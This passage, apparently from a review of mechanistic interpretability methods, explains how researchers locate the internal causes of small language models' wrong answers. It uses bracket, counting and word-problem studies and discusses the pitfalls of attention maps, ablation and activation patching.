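The seven models are small and several generations old. They almost never made a mistake with one or two brackets, but most of them failed with four. The table also shows how many of each model's attention heads individually favour the right token.

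| Model | Three brackets right | Four brackets right | Heads accurate on one task | Heads accurate on two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 23 | 4 |

To get the head counts, the team applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last position, ignoring all other components. A head is right on a prompt if it gives the correct token a logit at least as high as any of the other three tokens. It counts as accurate on a task if it is right on at least 70% of the task's prompts.

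Head 0 of layer 30 in CodeLlama was the only head in any of the models that was accurate on all four tasks. It was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. It attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. So this lookup works, yet CodeLlama gets 13% of the four-bracket prompts wrong. In nearly all of those errors, the head must have promoted the right token while the rest of the network outweighed it.

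The team scored neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer, in the same way. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input and can be negative. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama has an average multiplier of −1.04 when the answer is one bracket, which raises the logit for one bracket. When the answer is four, the multiplier averages +1.29, which raises the logit for four. Because the vector is fixed, this also raises the logit for three, a wrong answer.

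In a further test, the team counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token a logit at least half as large as the highest it gave any token. Some components promoted the right token on most prompts that needed it (high recall), but none promoted a token only when it was right (high precision). The model's choice therefore depends on the sum of many components' contributions, most of which also support wrong answers.

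### Strengthening the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues argue that the models fail because unreliable components drown out the reliable ones, and not because they lack a sound mechanism. To test this, they ranked the heads by the number of tasks on which each was accurate. They broke ties by F1, a combination of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2 at every position in the text. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four brackets. With three brackets, five heads were enough, while strengthening sixty neurons had no effect. Six of the seven models reached about 100% on every task with at most sixty heads. GPT-2 Small still failed with four brackets, and the team could not find out why.

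To repair the errors, the team strengthened the same heads in all four tasks. The models still closed one or two brackets correctly, so the heads don't simply push towards longer rows of brackets. In the study of wrong signs, by contrast, steering Llama away from a minus also ruined most of its correct minuses. Strengthening 20 heads also barely changed CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores on HumanEval, a general programming test, and raised Llama2's from 11.6% to 17.1%.

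However, a jump in accuracy from 0% to 100% may reflect a small change inside the network. The prompts in each task are nearly identical, so their logit margins are probably similar. If the correct token trailed by 0.5 logits on every prompt, adding 0.6 to its logit would correct them all. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the method's effect.

The gains were much smaller in arithmetic, where the problems vary more. The team strengthened 30 heads and tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 500. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose the most, from 14.4% to 34.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model that was already fairly accurate gained between 0.1 and 6 points. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction. Strengthening heads can only help if some of them favour the right answer, so GPT-2 XL may lack a sound mechanism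 for addition and subtraction, rather than having one that other components overpower.

### A mechanism without a single location

The bracket study gives a mechanistic explanation without naming a single faulty component. It identifies components that favour the right token, describes how their outputs combine with those of the other components, and correctly predicts that strengthening them changes the answer. The combined output can be wrong without any one step in the calculation being at fault.

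The repair alone doesn't prove that the opposition is spread out, though. Suppose ten reliable heads contribute +2 to the margin and everything else contributes −3, which gives a margin of −1. Doubling the ten heads raises it to +1 and corrects the answer. But the −3 could come from 300 components at −0.01 each or from a single bad head, and the repair would work equally well. The evidence for many unreliable components comes from scoring them one by one. Weakening them, first singly and then in groups, would test whether any one of them is enough to cause the error. (In the coin puzzle, removing a single head that favoured the wrong name often did restore the right one.)

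Fixing an error by strengthening certain heads is only weak evidence that the error originated in them. Rai and colleagues compared their own ranking of Pythia's heads with a baseline ranking from activation patching. Strengthening four heads from their ranking raised accuracy with four brackets to about 100%, and so did strengthening four different heads from the baseline. Strengthening the one head that both rankings selected made no difference. Testing only one of these sets might have led someone to conclude that its four heads were the source of the error.

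Strengthening a head that matters for the task can lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also strengthening five heads that do intermediate work at earlier positions reduced it to 4%.

### Counting ten apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave five small models the word "apple" written ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how many times the word appears. Three gave a wrong number. Each always gave the same answer because the experiment ran a single prompt at temperature 0.

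A natural explanation is that attention concentrates on a few of the identical words, so the model misses the others. To test this, Venkatesh used entropy to measure how evenly the last position spreads its attention over the list. For ten words, entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, about 2.30, when all the words receive equal attention. The table shows averages over all layers.

| Model | Answer for ten apples | Entropy, ten apples | Entropy, nine apples and a banana |
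|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 2.05 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 2.13 | 2.12 |

Venkatesh compares the two entropy columns and treats the list with the banana as the successful case. But all five models miscounted the apples in that list too, so for the three weaker models the comparison is between two failures.

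Comparing the models on ten apples is more informative. The three that miscounted have entropies between 2.05 and 2.17, and the two that counted correctly have 2.04 and 2.13, which rules out a general collapse of attention in the models that fail. Comparing one model's successes with its own failures would be better still. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, counts the ten apples correctly when commas separate them.

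An average can easily hide one faulty head. If one of Llama-3.2-1B's 512 heads put all its attention on a single apple, that head's entropy would be 0, but the average entropy over all heads would fall by only about 0.004. In Venkatesh's results for layer 28 of Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the banana receives on average 0.36 times as much attention as an apple, but one head gives it 5.9 times as much.

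Entropy also doesn't measure what a head copies, so a head could spread its attention evenly over the list and still write the wrong number into the residual stream. The measurement covers only the last position, but the model may do some of the counting at the positions of the apples.

### An MLP layer that changes the number

Venkatesh argues instead that the models count correctly and that a late MLP layer then overwrites the result. Part of the evidence comes from linear probes that estimate the number of apples from the last position's internal state. In Llama-3.2-1B, their estimates were nearly perfect from the first layer on.

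However, the probes may have measured the prompt's length instead of the number of apples. Venkatesh trained them on 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could get the number right from the last token's position alone. Putting varying amounts of other text before the list would separate the count from the length.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens shows the leading number changing from 12 to 8, the wrong answer, at the MLP of layer 14 of 16. The number is 12 both before and after that layer's attention. But 12 was also wrong, so the layer replaces one wrong number with another. Before layer 14, the leading number was 12 for every list that Venkatesh tested, from 7 to 15 apples.

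Removing this MLP layer's output didn't correct any of the wrong answers. With 10 apples, the model still answered 8, so that error doesn't depend on the layer. With 12 or 15 apples, its answer changed from 8 to 16. With 8 apples, where the intact model was right, it answered 7.

The evidence is better in Llama-3.2-3B, where Venkatesh traced the error mainly to the MLP in layer 26 of 28. Replacing that layer's output with its average output on lists of different words gave correct answers for 8, 9 and 11 apples. The answers for 10 and 12 apples were off by one, and with 15 apples the model still answered 14. Even this result is hard to interpret. The model wrongly answers 11 when counting ten different words, and after the replacement it answered 11 for both 10 and 11 apples, so the replacement may have carried some preference for 11.

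The effect of layer 26 depends on how the list is formatted. With spaces between the apples, the layer favoured the wrong number by 1.75 logits. Separating them with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made Llama-3.2-3B answer correctly, and the layer then favoured the right number by 2.1 to 4.1 logits.

Information about the separators can reach the layer 26 MLP at the last position only through attention. Venkatesh also found that some rewordings of the question avoid the error, and concludes from this that the trigger comes before layer 26. So even if the MLP writes the wrong number, an earlier attention head may have supplied the input that caused the error.

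### Word problems with and without written reasoning

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for the heads that make written reasoning useful. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 arithmetic word problems. The model solved 21 when the prompt included an example of step-by-step reasoning and 10 when the example gave only an answer.

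The researchers then copied head outputs from the run with reasoning into the run without it:

1. They took one head's output at one token of the written reasoning and put it into the same head in the direct run, just after the words "The answer is".
2. They repeated this for every head and every token of the reasoning.
3. They grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and picked the three heads with the best average effect in each group.
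4. They copied the outputs of all the chosen heads at once, usually about a dozen per problem.

Copying one head at a time had no meaningful effect. The joint patch recovered an average of 17.8% of the difference in margin over the 32 problems. Karim and colleagues used the same measure when they patched late layers. The results varied widely between problems. In one addition problem the recovery was −31%, so the patch moved the margin in the wrong direction. The highest recovery was 93%, but the model got that problem wrong both with and without reasoning.

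Dura and colleagues also compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using a distance that ranges from 0 for identical predictions to at most 0.69. The patch reduced the distance between the two runs from 0.387 to 0.242. Copying heads from the reasoning for a different problem reduced it almost as much, to 0.259. A different problem usually has a different answer, so most of the patch's effect probably didn't come from supplying the right number. The heads may have carried more general information, for example that a number should come next.

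### Many small causes or the wrong heads

Dura and colleagues conclude that the effect of written reasoning depends on many heads working together. Their results support this, since every single-head patch failed but copying several heads at once helped. But an 18% recovery would also be expected if they had picked the wrong heads, and several features of the method make that plausible.

The ranking relies on single-head effects that were too small to matter individually, so chance could have decided which heads ranked highest. Grouping tokens by part of speech makes this worse. In "5 + 8 = 13", all three numbers belong to the same group, although only 13 is the answer. A head that carries the answer from "13" would get a mediocre score once its effect there is averaged with its effects at "5" and "8".

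The researchers also always chose three heads per group. They copied no MLP outputs, so the patch can't restore any difference that arises in those layers. In 11 of the 32 problems, the patch copied from a run with reasoning that was itself wrong.

In a separate test, the researchers removed the chosen heads while the model wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%, and to 37.5% when they removed the same number of random heads instead, so the chosen heads matter for written reasoning. But many of the damaged answers lost the phrase "The answer is" or mixed in material from the example, which suggests that the heads have general functions in writing an answer. The test doesn't show why the intact model fails when it answers directly.

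Copying larger and larger sets of heads, up to all of them, would help settle the question. If recovery rose gradually, the effect would be spread over many heads. If it rose suddenly when a particular head was added, that would suggest the original selection had missed that head. If copying every head still recovered little, the difference would have to come from elsewhere, such as the MLP layers.

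There may also be no faulty lookup in the direct run. If the model never computes an intermediate result it needs, the attention heads can't retrieve it.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) traces errors in word problems to a different kind of fault. The researchers trained small models on synthetic problems, so they knew which quantities each solution needed and in what order. When a model calculated the wrong quantity, probes usually showed that its internal state had already wrongly marked that quantity as needed next or ready to calculate. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote its first step. They identify which quantity the model misjudged, but not which component caused the error.

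### "Many components", "not attention" and "not found"

It would be easy to count all of these studies as evidence that errors are diffuse, but they support different conclusions.

"Many components" means that the failure really is spread across the model. The bracket study comes closest to showing this, because it scored components individually and found several separate sets of heads that could restore the answer.

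An error that doesn't come from attention could still have a single compact cause, such as the late MLP layer that Venkatesh proposes. To support the claim that attention doesn't cause the counting errors, an experiment would have to test heads individually and at every position in the list.

The safest reading of the 18% in the word problems is "not found", which is a search result. Whether it is also evidence about the cause depends on how good the search was. Researchers could test the search by deliberately damaging one head in a model that answers correctly, then running the same search on the resulting errors. If it missed the damaged head, then finding no faulty head in an intact model would not be evidence that the cause is diffuse.

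## How ablation, patching and attention maps can point to the wrong component

A search inside a network can miss the component that caused an error, as may have happened with the word problems, or it can identify one that didn't. Attention maps, ablation and activation patching can each lead to the second mistake. Researchers broadly agree on remedies for some of these problems but not others.

### What attention weights leave out

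An attention map shows how much weight a head puts on each earlier position, but not what the head copies from it. A head with 80% of its weight on Carla's key could still get "green" mainly from a later mention that has only 5%. Gema and colleagues' score for retrieval heads avoids this because it includes what the head writes. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions an older remedy that takes the size of the copied vectors into account.

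Attention maps become harder to interpret with depth. In the first layer, the vector at "Carla" contains little more than information about that word and its position. By layer 20, it may also contain information about Bob that earlier heads put there, so a head attending to "Carla" could be fetching a fact about Bob. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compared attention scores with the dependencies that transformers had learned from their training data. The scores were fairly accurate in one-layer transformers but not very informative in deep ones.

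Adding up attention over a stretch of text favours long stretches. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, for example, gives 80% of it to an 800-token chain of thought. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attention three small reasoning models gave to their written reasoning while producing the final answer. One head in the first layer of R1-Llama-8B scored high although it attended almost evenly to earlier punctuation and prepositions. Strong attention also doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the reasoning, so the team used activation patching as well. They found that changing the model's internal state at key reasoning tokens could change the answer.

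The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy transformer that must return the bit stored at a given address in a row of memory cells. Flipping the bit at that address changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was performing the lookup. The attention maps showed this lookup when the memory was small. With a larger memory, attention from the final position barely concentrated on the right cell for most addresses, but patching the residual stream still showed the bit moving towards the output.

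The positions that get the most attention can also differ from the ones that matter most. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on sequences of numbers from the theory of elliptic curves. The model attended most to the entries for the primes 11 and 13, but when entries were ranked by the effect of patching them, 13 came second and 11 was outside the top ten. The entry for 31 had the largest effect, though it received less than 1% of the attention in the head that the study lists. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a model that assigns weights to the outputs of earlier layers instead of to tokens. In its MLP layers, the original input vector had less than half the weight of the most recent output, but removing it did five times as much damage.

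Attention maps can also point to the right component. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), one attention layer focused on a few positions and another attended widely. Patching the focused layer alone had the same effect as patching both, so the focused layer carried the information, as the maps had suggested.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

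The standard criticism of attention maps comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which predates today's language models and studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if a word's input vector changed slightly. They also found very different attention weights that gave almost the same predictions, so neither set of weights can be the only explanation for a prediction.

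In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's first finding but disputed what the second one shows. Jain and Wallace had changed a trained network's attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation without being the only one.

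They tested this on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. First, they trained versions in which the attention weights were always equal. Then they trained a network to make nearly the same predictions as the original, but with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. Finally, they gave the original and the altered attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

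| Task | Full network, learned weights | Full network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, learned weights | Simple network, alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

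The learned weights helped the simple network in every task, and the alternative weights were much worse in all but one, so the learned weights do contain information about which words matter for the task. But equal weights lowered the full network's score only slightly on film reviews and sentences, and by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. An attention map can't explain much about a network that performs almost as well with equal attention weights.

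Neither side showed that a highly weighted word caused a particular prediction. Researchers usually address this by treating an attention map as a source of hypotheses and testing them by intervening. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of the field, traces this shift. It also cites 2019 experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing the most attended words often had little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes did great damage.

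### Attention that predicts errors

Attention can predict whether an answer will be wrong without causing the error. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul et al. (2023) asked Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters more than 40,000 factual questions, such as what year a certain basketball player was born. They measured how strongly the last position attended to the words the answer had to fit, such as the player's name. This attention tended to be stronger when the models answered correctly.

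The team then trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the attention weights of all heads on those words. It did about as well as the model's own confidence in its answer, and combining the two usually worked best. In the two smaller models, the classifier could use the early layers alone to stop a run that was likely to fail. This halved the computing time on failures for most datasets without lowering average performance.

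Low attention to a player's name may not have caused the models to get the birth year wrong. The same attention weights also predicted how well known the player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, and the models were more accurate about well-known players. Perhaps a familiar name attracts more attention and the model also knows the birth year. If it never learned the year, attending more to the name won't supply it. Attention did predict errors better than popularity did, but the team measured popularity by counting links on a player's page in the database Wikidata, which is only a rough guide to how often a name appeared in training.

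A causal test would increase the attention on the name and check whether the answer improves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave this to future work. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya ran a related experiment on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they thought might help models carry information through a sentence. They added up to 2 to the matching scores of these tokens before the softmax in every head. At the strongest setting, attention to the tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This had no reliable effect on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, may have harmed a 3-billion-parameter one, and gave mixed results in OPT-1.3B.

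More attention doesn't automatically improve predictions, but the result doesn't settle the question about names, because Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while the benefit was missing at distances of 40 to 90. The increase is also surprisingly small. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by e², or about 7.4, before the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. In a single head, an increase of about 20% after the softmax would mean that these tokens already had roughly 80% of the attention, leaving little room for more.

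### What replaces a removed output

Ablation tests a component directly, but the result depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a head adds between 4.8 and 5.2 units of some direction to the residual stream, depending on the prompt. Setting its output to zero removes about 5 units that later layers always receive, so the model may break down. Replacing the output with its average of 5 changes the stream by at most 0.2 units. Zeroing therefore tests whether the network needs the head at all, while averaging tests whether it needs what the head adds for this prompt.

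The second question is usually more relevant to an error. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider averages slightly better than zeros, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Li and colleagues used zeros in the coin puzzle, so the ten "basic" heads that seemed necessary for every answer may only add something nearly constant that every later layer relies on, rather than gather information. Replacing their outputs with averages would help distinguish these two possibilities.

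An average can still be unrealistic. If a head writes +1 for the second person mentioned and −1 for the third, its average could be 0, a value it never produces. Resampling avoids this by using the head's output from another prompt, but that output may contradict the rest of the run. If one head signals "third person" while the others signal "second", the model may fail because of the false information, even if it could have answered correctly without the head.

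For most situations, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing a component's outputs with those from a carefully chosen second prompt. This limits the change to what differs between the two prompts, and it usually keeps the model's internal states closer to those that occur in ordinary use. The recommendation has wide support, but zeroing the outputs remains common because it requires no second prompt.

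### When other components compensate

A component can be important even if removing it changes almost nothing. In GPT-2 Small, researchers found backup heads that contribute little until the heads they back up are removed. Suppose head A normally supplies the right answer, "blue", and head B is its backup. When A is removed, B makes up for 70% of what A contributed, a figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite from earlier work on such compensation.

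| Heads removed | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Everything else | Margin for "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | +0.5 | −1 | +2.5 |
| A | 0 | +2.6 | −1 | +1.6 |
| B | +3 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The model still answers correctly if either head is removed, but fails if both are. Removing one head at a time and counting wrong answers would therefore suggest that neither head matters. Measuring the margin is more informative because it falls by 0.9 when A is removed, although this drop still understates A's contribution of 3.

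McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), and Rushing and Nanda took up the subject in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). McGrath and colleagues illustrate it with a small model in which an early component outputs x, normally equal to some input u, and a later one responds with f:

y = x + f

Removing a component can leave a model's result unchanged even when the component is useful or has its output cancelled later. Suppose the component outputs x and a later component adds f, so the result is x + f. In self-repair, f is 0 while x has its usual value u, and becomes u if anything changes x. With u = 5, the intact model gives 5 + 0 = 5, and removing x gives 0 + 5 = 5, so the component is useful but has a backup. In an arrangement called erasure, f is always −x, so the later component always cancels x. The intact model then gives 5 −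 5 = 0, and removing x gives 0 + 0 = 0. Measuring f in the intact model distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in self-repair and −5 in erasure.

A model can compensate for a removed head even without a backup head, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size before applying the output matrix. If removing a head shrinks the vector by a fifth, the rescaling multiplies everything that remains by 1.25, including other support for the same answer.

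Removing a bad head may also leave the answer as "green" because another head takes over the same mistake. In other cases, removing a head may activate a backup that supplies the correct answer, "blue". That would show that the model has another way to reach the right answer, but the removed head's lookup may not have been the original problem.

Researchers can measure a head's direct contribution by removing it while holding all later components at their original values, so that none of them can compensate. They can test whether a group of heads shares a job by removing the whole group at once. Both methods are well established, but testing every group is impractical. The 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B form 306,936 pairs and far more groups of three. The late layers that wrote the wrong plus and minus signs posed a simpler version of the same problem.

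### Why the direction of a patch matters

Activation patching needs a run where the model succeeds and one where it fails. Researchers can copy activations from the successful run into the failed one to see which restore the right answer, or copy them in the other direction to see which make the model fail. The two tests can identify different components.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with three components, A, B and C, where only C affects the output directly. In an AND arrangement, C works only if A and B both do. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough. If everything in the bad run is wrong and everything in the good run is right, copying one output at a time has these effects:

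| Arrangement | Good A or good B into the bad run | Good C into the bad run | Bad A or bad B into the good run | Bad C into the good run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Still wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| OR | Right | Right | Still right | Wrong |

In the AND case, copying good values finds only C, because correcting either A or B alone leaves the other wrong. Copying bad values finds all three. In the OR case, copying good values finds all three and copying bad values finds only C.

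Their example of an AND arrangement is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron activates when both words are present. Suppose the bad run has two random words in their place. Patching in the head's output from the good run doesn't restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Patching in the neuron's output does, because that output was computed from both words. A patch at a late component therefore also carries over the results of the earlier steps that the component depends on.

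*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, describes an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. In the AND case, that conclusion would be wrong for both A and B, because each carries necessary information.

Real errors complicate the table, because some parts of a failed run are still correct. In an AND arrangement where A has failed but B is sound, copying a good A into the failed run restores the answer and copying a good B does not, so patching finds the fault. If both have failed, correcting them one at a time finds neither fault. In an OR arrangement, a wrong answer means that both have failed, but correcting either one restores the answer, so a researcher who stopped after the first successful repair would miss the second faulty head.

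Patching in both directions is now standard advice. Path patching, a related method that Tang and colleagues used for boxes, can show whether a component acts directly or through another one. But even a patch that works in both directions shows where information takes effect in a run, which may be downstream of where it originated. *Weight Patching* (2026) tries to get closer to the origin by transferring weights between a specialized model and its base model, instead of activations between runs.

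### What the second prompt changes

Patching can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks about Angela Merkel's country and the other about Joe Biden's, patching can find components that distinguish the two people. But it will miss a component that identifies the answer as a country, even if that component is necessary, because it does the same thing in both runs.

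Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much choices in the patching setup affect the results. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name at the end. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed most of these heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost all of their methods found all three.

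They also compared swapping a word with adding random noise to its input vector, as in the causal tracing that Hase and colleagues tested. The name-copying heads normally put 58% of their attention on "Mary". After a swap, the heads attended to the new correct name in the same way. After noise, they put 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". So the noise disturbed how the heads work as well as removing information. It also made one early head appear to harm the answer, although there is good evidence that the head helps.

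The choice between adding noise and swapping words to corrupt a prompt also affects where facts seem to be stored. In GPT-2 XL, patching with noise had suggested that middle MLP layers were especially important for recalling facts. With swapped words, the peak effect in those layers was only a half to a fifth as high. Part of the original peak also came from patching several neighbouring layers at once. Patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the individual layers' effects.

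Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, trying different words, and patching single layers before groups of layers. Word swaps are harder to use for errors that depend on the text's length or format. For instance, Sandoval's patches for the 9.11 error used prompts whose words did not line up.

### How the score can mislead

The same change in logit margin shifts probability more when the answers are nearly tied. With two possible answers, adding 2 to a margin of −6 raises the right answer's probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, while adding 2 to a margin of −1 raises it from 27% to 73%. If importance is measured by the change in probability, a component that adds 2 in both cases looks almost thirty times as important in the second.

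Probability also can't fall below zero, so it can hide harmful components. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with names, swapping a word reduced the probability of "Mary" to 3% on average, so a harmful head could lower it by at most another 3 percentage points. One head known to be harmful lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to meet their threshold, but it showed up clearly in the logit margin. Similarly, when Qwen2.5-7B was nearly certain of the wrong name in the coin puzzle, removing a head that supported the right name could hardly reduce that name's probability further.

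Counting right and wrong answers is an even cruder measure. If ten heads each add 0.3 to a margin that starts at −2.9, the tenth changes the answer from wrong to right, although it adds no more than any of the others.

Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, therefore generally prefer the logit margin. But a patch that damages the model can improve this margin and look like a repair. Suppose "blue" has a logit of 2 and "green" has 5 in the bad run, giving a margin of −3, and the margin in the good run is +3. A patch that disrupts everything and reduces both logits to 1 gives a margin of 0. By the measure that Karim and colleagues used for late layers, this patch has restored half of the margin, even though "blue" now scores lower than before. Reporting the two logits separately shows this drop and requires no extra computation.

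### A direction that the model doesn't use

Researchers can patch a single direction within a component's output instead of copying the whole output. This is more precise, but the patch can change the answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a component's output has two coordinates. The first is +1 in good runs and −1 in bad ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond strongly if it changed. A different component produces the model's answer. Copying the whole output from a good run into a bad one changes (−1, 0) to (+1, 0), which has no effect because only the unread coordinate changes.

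Now suppose a researcher patches only the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The patch adds the difference between the two runs along that direction:

(−1, 0) + [(2, 0) · v] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer changes. The patch took a real difference, which no layer reads, and turned it into a signal that later layers read but that never occurs in ordinary runs. The direction therefore appears to carry the answer, although neither coordinate does in ordinary runs. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction that changes the answer most, because that search favors directions that combine coordinates in this way.

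Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in a 2024 reply that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition. Almost any direction can be split into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, so such a split isn't enough to reject a direction.

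One useful check is to patch the component's whole output as well. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole output does not, the direction needs a closer look. A second check is to remove the unread part from the direction and repeat the patch. In the example, this leaves only the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs, so the patch has no effect. Researchers agree less on what to conclude when a direction passes some of these tests and fails others.

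### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even a carefully tested explanation may not be the only one. A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. In the OR arrangement, A and C form a circuit that gives the right answer, and so do B and C. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers usually show that their circuit is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest possible.

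The same components may also fit more than one description of what they compute. Take the rule that an output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs, p and q, is 1. A network could follow either of these procedures:

- check that at least one input is 1, then check that they are not both 1
- check for "p without q", check for "q without p", and accept either

The two algorithms agree on all four possible inputs, so the network's answers can't distinguish them. The intermediate results could distinguish them if the network computed only one algorithm's set, but a network with spare capacity might compute both. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues studied small networks trained on logical rules of this kind. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour and that several algorithms could fit the network.

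This problem has no generally accepted remedy. Requiring the smallest circuit helps only if there is a single smallest one, and a model may not use the simplest method available. Large models, too, probably have many overlapping circuits, because some of their heads serve as backups for each other.

Removing any one of several heads can correct the same error, so the repair alone doesn't show which head is responsible. Suppose three heads each contribute −2 to the margin for the correct answer, "blue", and everything else contributes +5, for a total of −1. Removing any one of the three raises the margin to +1 and corrects the answer. Comparing the failed run with similar runs that the model gets right can narrow the choice. If two of the heads also contribute −2 in those runs and the third contributes nothing, the third is the one whose behaviour changed, though its input may have caused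 the change.

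## What must be shown before an error is assigned to one step

Attributing a model's wrong answer to a bad lookup by one attention head involves several claims, and an experiment can support some of them without supporting the others. The table lists these claims in order, with a test for each.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| This written step made the answer wrong | The model often succeeds when it continues from just before the step, and almost never when it continues from just after it |
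| This component affects the step | Changing the component changes the step on new cases, while changing similar components has much less effect |
| This component causes the model's natural errors | Correcting it repairs a large share of the errors that the intact model made, and leaves right answers alone |
| It does so beyond the studied prompts | The same component, chosen in advance, accounts for the same kind of error in new wording and new tasks |

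### The first false step and the decisive one

Suppose a model works out a shopping bill in eight steps. In step 2 it writes that 51 is a prime number, which is false but plays no part in the solution. In step 5 it adds a discount that it should have subtracted, which makes the answer wrong. A researcher who looked inside the network at step 2, because the first false statement is there, would be explaining a mistake that didn't affect the answer.

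In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled the first false step, if any, in 237 solutions that leading models wrote to very hard physics questions. They did not label the step most responsible for the answer, because that takes a second, less reliable judgement about what each step caused. Of the 107 solutions with an error, 24 still had the right answer. In eight of those, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven the answer happened not to depend on it. The error damaged the argument for the answer in only two. A wrong answer can also follow a harmless first error, though the team did not count how often this happened.

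Annotators often disagree even about which step is the first false one. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, and two language models in debate labelled all of them. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. In a task such as the coin puzzle, a program can identify the first false step. In other tasks, researchers may be tracing the internal cause of a step that another expert would not have picked.

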